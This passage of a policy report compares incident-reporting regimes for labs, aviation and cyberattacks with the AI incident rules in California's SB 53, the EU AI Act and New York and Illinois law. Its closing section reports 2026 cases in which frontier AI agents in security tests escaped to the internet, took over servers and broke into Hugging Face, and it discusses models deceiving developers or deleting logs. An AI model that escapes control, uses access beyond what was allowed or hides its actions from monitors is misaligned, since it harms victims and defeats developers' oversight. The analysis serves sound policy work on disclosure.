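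A separate form that went to the same staff and the same database would avoid most of this problem. It would make a needlestick look less like a crime, while letting CDC compare it with losses at the same entity. But it would do little for entities that fear punishment, because CDC would still receive the report and could suspend their registrations.

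## Do other reporting systems get fuller reports?

Some do, but none gives a reliable rate of incidents. Canadian laboratories report to their regulator, as American ones do, but Canada collects and publishes much more about why accidents happen. People who work in American aviation send NASA about 11,000 voluntary reports a month and get limited protection from penalties in return. Companies that must tell investors about cyberattacks disclose little beyond the fact of the attack. A law that requires confidential reports to a federal cybersecurity agency still had no final rule in November 2026.

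| System | Who receives the report | What the reporter risks | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents (mandatory) | The regulator | Penalties, suspension, an FBI inquiry | Yearly totals |
| Canadian laboratories (mandatory) | The regulator | Scrutiny from the agency that inspects them | Yearly analysis of rates and causes, data files |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (voluntary) | NASA | Little, if the mistake was inadvertent and caused no accident | Reports with the names removed |
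| SEC cyber filings (mandatory if material) | Investors and everyone else | A falling share price, lawsuits | The whole filing |
| CIRCIA cyber reports (mandatory once the rule takes effect) | The cybersecurity agency | Little from the report itself | Summaries with the names removed |

### Canada's laboratories

Licensed laboratories in Canada must report incidents without delay to the Public Health Agency of Canada. The agency's surveillance system, Laboratory Incident Notification Canada (LINC), has operated since December 2015. The reporting duty covers exposures to any pathogen or toxin in Risk Group 2 or higher, which includes common bacteria such as *Staphylococcus aureus*. LINC therefore covers a much wider range of work than FSAP does, and that work is less dangerous on average.

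The Canadian agency also inspects the laboratories that report to it. Failing to report is an offense and can lead to more inspections or new license conditions, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Most common pathogens in non-exposure incidents*. Canadian laboratory managers therefore have much the same reasons as American ones to be guarded in what they report.

LINC received 185 reports in 2024 (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*). Of these, 102 were about possible exposures, 67 about incidents that exposed nobody, and 16 about other events. The agency confirmed 71 of the exposures, which affected 132 people. One person had a confirmed laboratory infection and two had suspected ones. In 2023 there were 207 reports and 63 confirmed exposures (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025, *Surveillance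 of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*).

Canadian laboratories report each exposure in two stages. They first send a notification, which in 2024 arrived a median of five days after the incident. They must then file a follow-up report with the results of their investigation, including root causes and corrective actions. American laboratories must put all of this on Form 3 within seven days, when they may not yet know why the incident happened.

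The follow-up reports make it possible to count root causes. In 2024, laboratories cited human factors, such as a lapse in concentration or a skipped step, in 44 of the 71 confirmed exposures. They cited written procedures in 27, equipment in 24, training in 23, management and oversight in 20, and communication in 18. The average exposure had more than two root causes. FSAP publishes no comparable figures. Its reports to Congress list "causes" such as needlesticks and spills, but these describe how an accident happened, and LINC counts them separately as "occurrence types".

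Some of the Canadian answers could still be defensive. Citing "human factors" blames the worker without explaining why the worker made a mistake. LINC's examples of an "other" root cause include unpredictable movement by a research animal, which would also cover the university official's explanation that the mouse moved unexpectedly. But in more than a quarter of the exposures, laboratories told their own regulator that weak management or oversight had contributed. A manager trying to reveal as little as possible would have left that out, so laboratories evidently can be candid with an enforcer, at least when the form lists their own failings as an option.

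Laboratories also described what happened in their own words in 70 of the 71 cases. Tran and colleagues found from these descriptions that staff had often been handling cultures on an open bench without knowing that they contained a more dangerous pathogen. Staff wore gloves in most cases but were less consistent about masks and eye protection. Other laboratories could use these specific lessons.

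### What the Canadian rate can and cannot measure

There were 71 exposures across 1,052 active licenses in 2024, a rate of 67.5 per 1,000 licenses. The rate was 61.5 in 2023 and averaged 55.5 from 2016 to 2023, but the 2024 rate was not statistically significantly different from that average. Tran and colleagues suggest that the recent rise may have come from laboratories returning to normal work after the pandemic or becoming more familiar with the reporting process. They acknowledge that laboratories may be underreporting and that nobody can estimate by how much.

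American registered entities reported 41 releases with exposure in 2024, or about 180 per 1,000 entities, which is higher than the corresponding Canadian figure. The difference doesn't show that American laboratories are more dangerous or more honest, because an American entity can run many laboratories, FSAP counts potential exposures, and 93 percent of Canadian licenses are for Risk Group 2, which includes nothing as dangerous as anthrax.

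Canada's hospital laboratories hold licenses, so LINC could calculate that they had 157 exposures per 1,000 licenses in 2024. The United States can't calculate this rate because most of its hospital laboratories are unregistered and FSAP has no count of them. The Canadian figure is crude, because a large hospital counts the same as a small one.

The rates for different sectors are also hard to interpret. From 2016 to 2023, academic laboratories averaged 107 exposures per 1,000 licenses a year, and private companies averaged 11.5. As with the American entities that reported nothing, the companies' lower rate could come from safer work or from poorer reporting.

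Outsiders can at least look for patterns themselves. The agency published LINC's data as downloadable files in June 2025 and updated the entry in January 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Exposure, non-exposure and other reporting data from licensed facilities in Canada* (2025), the files cover exposure notifications, follow-up reports and incidents without exposure. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) used the agency's data to analyze all 1,058 people affected by exposures from 2016 to 2024, including their roles, education and years of experience. About 3 percent developed an infection.

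Canada also accepts voluntary reports of incidents outside the legal duty to report, such as those involving unprocessed blood samples or facilities that don't need a license. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Voluntary Incident Reporting* counts 213 of these, so some laboratories evidently report accidents to a regulator even when no law requires it.

### Aviation reports go to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing, but no system existed to pass the warning to TWA. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to collect such warnings and share them quickly. It asked NASA to run the new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened on April 15, 1976.

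The FAA chose NASA because it expected people not to trust a system run by an enforcer, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. NASA doesn't license pilots and can't fine them. Reporting is voluntary and done by individuals. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and ground staff. A mechanic can therefore report a problem without persuading a manager to do so, whereas under FSAP a technician's account normally passes through the responsible official.

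The protection has two parts. The FAA may not use a report to NASA in an enforcement case unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. And a pilot who inadvertently breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. This second protection does not cover anyone the FAA has found in violation of its rules in the previous five years. NASA date-stamps the part of the form with the reporter's name and returns it, so the pilot has proof of reporting and NASA keeps no record of who reported.

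NASA expected more than 100,000 reports in 2023, 52 percent more than in 2020, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) reported an average of 11,000 a month in 2025. At that pace, NASA receives more reports in a day than FSAP received in all of 2024. Aviation has far more workers than select agent laboratories, so the difference in volume is weak evidence of how candid each group is. Pilots' willingness to admit violations that the FAA might never have noticed is better evidence of candor.

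NASA removes identifying details from reports and publishes them in a searchable database, where airlines can look up cases similar to their own. It also sends alerts about urgent hazards to people who can act on them and prints lessons from reports in a newsletter.

But NASA warns users of the database not to use the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is. Reporting is voluntary, so the reports are not a representative sample of events. The count gives only a minimum. If NASA receives 500 reports of different flights straying from their assigned altitude, there were at least 500 such flights, but there could have been 600 or 50,000, because the reporting share *s* from the earlier formula is unknown.

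Much of the 52 percent increase probably came from the recovery in air traffic, because people flew much less in 2020 during the pandemic. NASA called the surge in 2023 a sign of a "healthy safety culture", which would mean that *s* had risen, and that may also be right.

By contrast, reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's voluntary program for charter operators declined in 2025. Regulatory violations fell too, from six in January to none in June. The foundation thought that improved safety or compliance, or seasonal changes in flying, might explain the drop, but it cautioned that employees might have stopped taking part. AIN considered this last explanation more likely because reports to NASA had stayed high. But a steady national total is weak evidence about charter companies, and the reports alone can't show which explanation is right.

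### Cyberattacks that companies must make public

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. They report it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing major events. According to Free Writings & Perspectives' *SIFMA and Other Industry Groups Petition SEC for Rescission of Cybersecurity Disclosure* (2025), companies must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely material impact on the business. The required items don't include the incident's root causes.

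The filing is public immediately, so a company risks a fall in its share price as well as lawsuits. In *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, Block (2025) examined 54 filings under Item 1.05 by 36 companies. Share prices fell by an average of 3.07 percent from the day before the filing to five trading days after it. They fell by 7.49 percent for companies with a market value under $2 billion and rose by 0.43 percent for larger ones. Block didn't adjust for overall market movements, and some of the filings may be updates on previously disclosed incidents. Still, the results suggest that smaller companies have a financial reason to avoid filing.

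The filings often contain little information. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the rule's first year, found that only seven of the 26 companies that used Item 1.05 identified a material impact in their first filing, and two more did so in an amendment. In a review that Ervine (2025) summarized, 23 percent of companies identified the attacker by name or type, and none disclosed paying a ransom. Half of the companies in that review later amended their filings, usually to add details about the impact or the repairs, so some gaps exist because companies know little after four days.

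Companies also moved away from Item 1.05 when they had a choice. In May 2024 SEC staff said that Item 1.05 was only for material incidents and that companies should disclose others elsewhere, for example under Item 8.01, a voluntary catch-all for "other events". Debevoise counted 17 companies using Item 1.05 before the statement and nine between the statement and the end of 2024, while the number using Item 8.01 for cyber incidents rose from six to 28. A count of only the mandatory filings would have shown a fall of almost half, even though more companies were disclosing cyber incidents.

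This pattern has continued. In *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy*, Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label about 293,000 filings from January 2022 to June 2026 by the events they described. They found 309 filings about cyber incidents, of which only 48 used Item 1.05. Since the rule took effect in December 2023, companies have disclosed roughly two-thirds of these incidents under other items.

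The same figures raise doubts about whether the rule increased disclosure at all. If the 48 filings are a third of those since the rule took effect, there were about 145 in the two and a half years after it and 165 in the two years before. This conflicts with IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025), which reported that more companies disclosed incidents. The estimate is rough, since about a quarter of the labels the model assigned across all kinds of event were wrong. But by both accounts, the filings are a poor guide to what happened. According to IT Brew, fewer than 10 percent of disclosed incidents came with a description of their material impact.

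### Cyberattacks that companies would report in confidence

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, to report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They will have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe it has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

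CIRCIA gives reporters much more protection than the select agent rules do. A CIRCIA report, like a Form 3, is exempt from disclosure under FOIA. CIRCIA also prevents private parties from using the report as evidence in a lawsuit, and generally prevents regulators from basing an enforcement action on information they got only from the report. A company that doesn't report loses these protections. If CISA suspects that a company has concealed an incident, it can demand information and then issue a subpoena, and regulators and prosecutors can use what the company hands over in response to the subpoena. Honest reporting should therefore be safer for a company that expects CISA to find out anyway.

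Nobody knows yet whether this works. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the final version. The government then planned to publish it in May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026*). In June 2026 CISA instead held town halls to gather more comments (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

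Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Others can report voluntarily, and a separate program can protect what they submit from disclosure. In November 2026 CISA introduced a more detailed form with questions about whether an incident involved malware, hacking, an insider or social engineering (tricking people into giving access). It also adopted a standard vocabulary for describing attackers' methods, so analysts can connect incidents at different organizations. Mascellino notes that CISA didn't say whether it would use this form under CIRCIA.

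Five banking groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to drop Item 1.05. They argue that confidential reports to bank regulators already give the government what it needs without showing attackers that a company is vulnerable, according to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*. If the SEC agreed, regulators would still hear about a serious attack on a bank, but investors might not.

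### Protection and checking

Protection from punishment seems to help most with incidents that the authorities would otherwise never hear about. A pilot who reports a minor violation to NASA gives up little and gains some of that protection. Confidentiality alone offers less protection. FSAP keeps reports confidential, but five of the 21 entities in the 2018 survey still named fear of punishment as an obstacle.

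Canada's experience suggests that regulators can learn about causes without granting immunity. Canadian laboratories report to the agency that inspects them but still identify root causes, including their own poor oversight. Giving them time to investigate and a list of specific causes to choose from probably helps. The systems differ in so many other ways that it is hard to say how much each feature contributes.

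NASA's approach would also be hard to copy in full. If a laboratory worker may have caught tularemia, health officials need to know immediately who and where the worker is, so they can't accept a report with the name removed. An anonymous channel could take near misses and torn gloves, but exposures and losses would still go to CDC under the laboratory's name.

Neither protection nor a legal duty is enough to produce a rate. For that, someone has to find out what share of incidents people report, using evidence that doesn't come from the reports. Suppose that inspectors go through the medical records of a random sample of laboratories and find 20 exposures that the laboratories should have reported. If the regulator received reports of 15 of them, the estimated reporting share is

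*s* ≈ 15/20 = 75 percent

If the regulator received 90 reports from all laboratories that year, the estimated number of detected exposures is 90/0.75, or 120. The method assumes that exposures in the medical records are as likely to be reported as any others. They are probably more likely to be reported, since somebody took them seriously enough to see a doctor, so the true share of detected exposures that are reported would be lower than 75 percent. The estimate also leaves out exposures that nobody noticed.

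Neither FSAP nor LINC publishes such a check, although both inspect laboratories and could collect the data. Once CIRCIA takes effect, CISA could use SEC filings to do a partial check. When a power company announces a serious cyberattack to its investors, CISA could look for the matching confidential report. The share of attacks with a match would be a first estimate of *s* for listed companies. If the SEC drops Item 1.05, CISA will have fewer public filings to check against.

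## What must frontier AI developers already report?

Frontier AI developers must report some incidents to California and the European Union, and from the start of 2027 they will have to report to New York and Illinois too. These laws cover much less than the select agent rules do. Under California's law, a developer must report the theft of model weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result, whereas a laboratory must report a missing vial even if it later finds it. No regulator appears to have published a count of AI incidents.

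### Who has to report in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires reports from "frontier developers". The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.

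Under SB 53, a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties if they don't. A company with a huge computing budget but little revenue would therefore have to report incidents but would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so.

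Like the cutoff for the select agent list, the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold determines which incidents count. California's law encourages developers to report an incident with a model just under the threshold but doesn't require it, however capable the model is. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". It doesn't have to review the definition of "critical safety incident".

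### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 counts any of the following as a critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out), that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
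- a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under the clause on weights, a developer that discovers an intruder has copied its best model's weights doesn't have to report the theft unless it injures someone, whereas a laboratory would have to report a stolen vial of a select agent immediately. The developer may never learn of an injury or be able to trace it to the stolen copy.

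The whistleblower section of the same bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly, counting the theft of weights even if it damages only property. But that definition helps determine which employees get protection, not what a company must report.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things:

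- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Given this definition, the clause on catastrophic risk seems to require harm on that scale. Damage of $1 billion is enough even if nobody is hurt, and "property" includes intangible property such as data. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count. If a model wiped out $50 million worth of hospital records, the harm would therefore fall far short, unless a patient died or was injured.

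The clause on loss of control requires only one injury, but the law doesn't define "loss of control". The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require harm, and it relies heavily on the developer's judgment. For example, a model doing routine coding work might delete the log entries that show it used a forbidden tool. One developer could conclude that this was deception that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, while another could call it a known fault that didn't change the risk and file no report. Laboratories have the same difficulty deciding whether to report a torn glove, but FSAP has issued guidance with example scenarios.

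The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fell below these thresholds, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake by vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in favor of a narrower one.

### What the report contains and who sees it

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

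The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. If a developer loses control of a model and the model shuts down a hospital's computers on Monday, patients are in danger, but the developer almost certainly has no duty to report while nobody has been hurt, unless the model also deceived it. If a patient dies on Tuesday because of the shutdown, the developer then has 24 hours to warn the authorities, since other patients are still in danger.

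The reporting mechanism must collect the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could probably satisfy this by writing that a model altered its monitoring logs during internal testing and that engineers have corrected the fault. That would be accurate but wouldn't give Cal OES the cause. Form 3 at least includes a question about the root causes of a release. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas Canada requires laboratories to follow up with the results of their investigation.

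Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where they and developers can submit reports confidentially. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, as CounselStack reproduces it, exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act. Cal OES and the attorney general may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that even lawmakers may get a redacted version.

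An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths, instead of 50 deaths or serious injuries, and would have sent incident reports straight to the attorney general, according to the California State Assembly's July 2025 analysis. SB 53 now sends the reports to an emergency agency, which puts some distance between the developer and the prosecutor. But the attorney general may also pass on reports, so presumably can obtain them, and is the only official who can sue for penalties. Nothing in SB 53 stops the attorney general from using a developer's own report against it, whereas CIRCIA, the federal law on cyberattacks, generally prevents regulators from doing this.

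A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company whose revenue has just passed $500 million, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers.

Starting on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. There are so few frontier developers that even a short description of an incident might identify one, so these restrictions could lead Cal OES to publish little more than the number of incidents.

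### How SB 53 compares with select agent reporting

| Feature | Select agents | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any theft, loss or release, even if nobody falls ill or the material turns up | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or deception that shows increased catastrophic risk |
| Who must report | Any individual or organization that discovers the incident | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
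| Deadline | Immediately, then a full form within seven calendar days | 15 days, or 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger |
| Recipient | CDC or APHIS, and usually the police for a theft or loss | Cal OES, or another appropriate authority within 24 hours |
| Secrecy | Exempt from the Freedom of Information Act | Exempt from the California Public Records Act |
| Published data | Yearly totals | Yearly anonymized report from 2027 |
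| Inspection power | Regular inspections, some of them unannounced | None in SB 53 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $250,000 for an individual, $500,000 for an organization | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

The two systems treat secrecy and publication in much the same way. They differ most in what triggers a report and in the power to inspect. FSAP's record of no thefts puts an upper limit on how often laboratories report thefts of whole vials. A record of no reported weight thefts in California wouldn't put a similar limit on weight thefts, because a developer could discover ten and not have to report any.

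SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to inspect developers the way FSAP inspects laboratories. The attorney general can investigate, and has subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But a subpoena usually follows an incident that is already known.

Employees could reveal some of what inspectors would find, including unreported incidents. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the law, and large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed something odd might not qualify. From 2027, the attorney general must publish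 anonymized information about these disclosures every year. Comparing this information with Cal OES's report could give a first hint of how much developers leave unreported.

Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could include a near miss that falls short of a critical safety incident. But they cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a developer that examines its risks less closely will have less to report.

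### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), both give developers 72 hours to report but use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as California. KPMG notes that New York's reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, while Illinois's emergency management and homeland security agency administers that state's law.

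The shorter deadline makes developers file already required reports sooner but adds few new ones. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the common definition. If one did, the developer would probably have to report it to all three states, so adding up the state totals could count one incident three times.

Two think tank reports describe these laws as a beginning. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, makes a similar case. It argues that governments may lock in bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence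 that public bodies can then check.

So far, the reporting duty relies more on trust than on verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues recognize that California still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They expect early decisions, including how Cal OES sorts the reports it receives, to influence how the state manages AI risks for years. One member of their writing group now works at Cal OES. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that could provide some of the verification (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). One creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors.

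### The European Union's duty to report serious incidents

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health;
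- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This list is broader than California's, but it doesn't fit AI models well. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* attributes this to the law's drafters, who wrote the definition of "serious incident" for AI systems, meaning products set up for a particular use. After ChatGPT's release, they added rules for the underlying models but didn't adapt the definition. "Property" on the list seems to mean physical objects, so a model could break into a company's servers and copy its data without that counting as a serious incident.

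The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that also treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Their examples include cyberattacks and the exfiltration of a model's parameters, whether by an intruder or by the model itself. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, has a similar provision. On this reading, a developer whose model's parameters were stolen would have to tell the AI Office even if nobody got hurt, although California wouldn't require a report in that case.

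Neither document is binding, but both matter because the Commission alone enforces this part of the law and says it will apply its own reading. Neither spells out when a breach is "serious", and a company could argue in court that its hacking incident wasn't covered. According to LawAI, OpenAI, which signed the code, told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but not about at least one other incident in 2026. The uncertainty may partly explain that omission.

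It's also unclear how far the duty covers unreleased models, which may be involved in the most worrying incidents. The AI Act broadly applies to models on the EU market. LawAI argues that if a released model helped cause an incident, the developer must report the whole incident, including any unreleased model's part in it. But an incident involving only unreleased models might still go unreported. The gap is smaller in California, where SB 53 covers unreleased models and requires developers to say whether an incident involved internal use.

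The AI Office can do more with a report than Cal OES can. The Office judged OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in insufficient and began looking into the incident, according to Fischer and Presta. EU regulators may also share what they learn with American ones. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, points out that the EU doesn't require an outside investigation of a serious incident or routine sharing of its lessons with other developers.

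### Have regulators published any counts?

As of early December 2026, no agency appears to have published statistics on the AI incident reports it has received. California's first yearly report isn't due until 2027, and Cal OES's web page explains how to file a report but doesn't list how many have arrived. New York and Illinois haven't started collecting reports. The AI Office has received at least one but doesn't seem to have published a total. GovAI found that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, AI companies and the companies their agents had broken into, and it doesn't mention reporting statistics as a source.

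### Proposals to widen the duty

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it became law, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, as well as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

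This would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but not much else. It probably wouldn't cover a model that escaped its sandbox without attacking anyone, or the theft of OpenAI's own weights. The emphasis on training and evaluation is also a little misleading, because SB 53 already covers a model in internal testing once its training has passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The bigger obstacle is that most of SB 53's clauses require serious harm.

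LawAI has proposed much wider amendments, which would require developers to report unauthorized access to unreleased weights, a model circumventing their controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone was harmed. LawAI chose these categories because they are observable events. FSAP's steady needlestick counts support this approach.

Several of LawAI's other proposals would address weaknesses that also affect select agent reporting:

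- Developers would have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid reporting by not looking. This would raise *d*, the share of incidents that staff detect.
- The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. It isn't publicly known whether the model mainly responsible for the July break-in passed the 10<sup>26</sup> line, and more efficient training will probably soon produce stronger models below it.
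- Cal OES could compel records and testimony, order a developer to investigate, and examine its systems with outside experts. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years.
- Cal OES could send confidential alerts to other developers with the same vulnerability, whereas CDC's letters go only to the reporting laboratory.

LawAI would also make developers report near misses, along with any other incident that they consider material to national security or to the public's health or safety. It argues that relying on the developer's opinion avoids legal uncertainty. It probably does, but it also makes the requirement hard to enforce, because a company that doesn't want to report an incident can decide that it wasn't material.

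GovAI also recommends that reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases and checking that developers fix what went wrong. To encourage candor, it suggests piloting a "safe harbor", which would give developers some protection from sanctions if they report early and fully. LawAI suggests something similar for the EU, modeled on aviation. Under the current code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but this protects developers much less than a promise not to punish them would.

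California may act first. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026) noted that AI agents had worked to defeat their developers' security protocols. According to LawAI, the order called for a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover losses of control like the July break-in. The state's recommendations, released on November 18, include expanded incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The governor's announcement leaves the details of the expanded reporting to a longer report.

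These are still recommendations, and the legislature would have to change the law to adopt them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Fischer and Presta conclude that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to several layers of controls and audits. The following month, the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the task force then put Emil Michael,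 a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents to federal officials. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

A formal federal process could reduce what California learns. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. The federal standard doesn't have to make developers send reports to California, so if developers chose to follow it, their incidents could be missing from the state's yearly totals.

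## What did the AI security incidents of 2026 show about disclosure?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each acknowledged that models had attacked real people or organizations during security tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI mostly disclosed incidents within about a week of recognizing them, but some had gone unnoticed for months. California's SB 53 probably didn't require any of these disclosures.

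| Incident | Who noticed | Who heard first | When the public heard | Did an AI law require a report? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Law enforcement | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI | Probably not in California; arguably in the EU | Outside investigation, subpoenas, a lawsuit |
| Anthropic's first three, from April | Anthropic, July 23–24 | The victims and a contractor, July 27 | July 30 | Probably not in California; unclear in the EU | Outside investigation, new controls on testing |
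| Anthropic's fourth, January | Anthropic, in August | Unclear | September 9 | Probably not in California; unclear in the EU | Added to the same investigation |
| AISI's, July 25–28 | AISI, July 28 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, July 28 | August 4 | No, AISI isn't a developer | Tighter controls, a planned outside review |
| Meta's, date unclear | Unclear | Unclear | August 5 | Probably not in California; unclear in the EU | A senator's letter |
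| Google's, May | Unclear | Unclear | September | Probably not in California; unclear in the EU | Unclear |

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems, reported it to law enforcement and told the public on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system, but the company didn't know whose model the system used.

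OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that around May 26 an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. After another alert on July 5, staff found that agents had taken over an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline and, on July 6, told the software's maker about the flaw. It resumed testing on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

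A laboratory would have had to report the equivalent of the May incident as a release, but SB 53 has no such category.

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI staff to files its agents had collected, including Hugging Face credentials. The two companies compared findings on July 20 and realized they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

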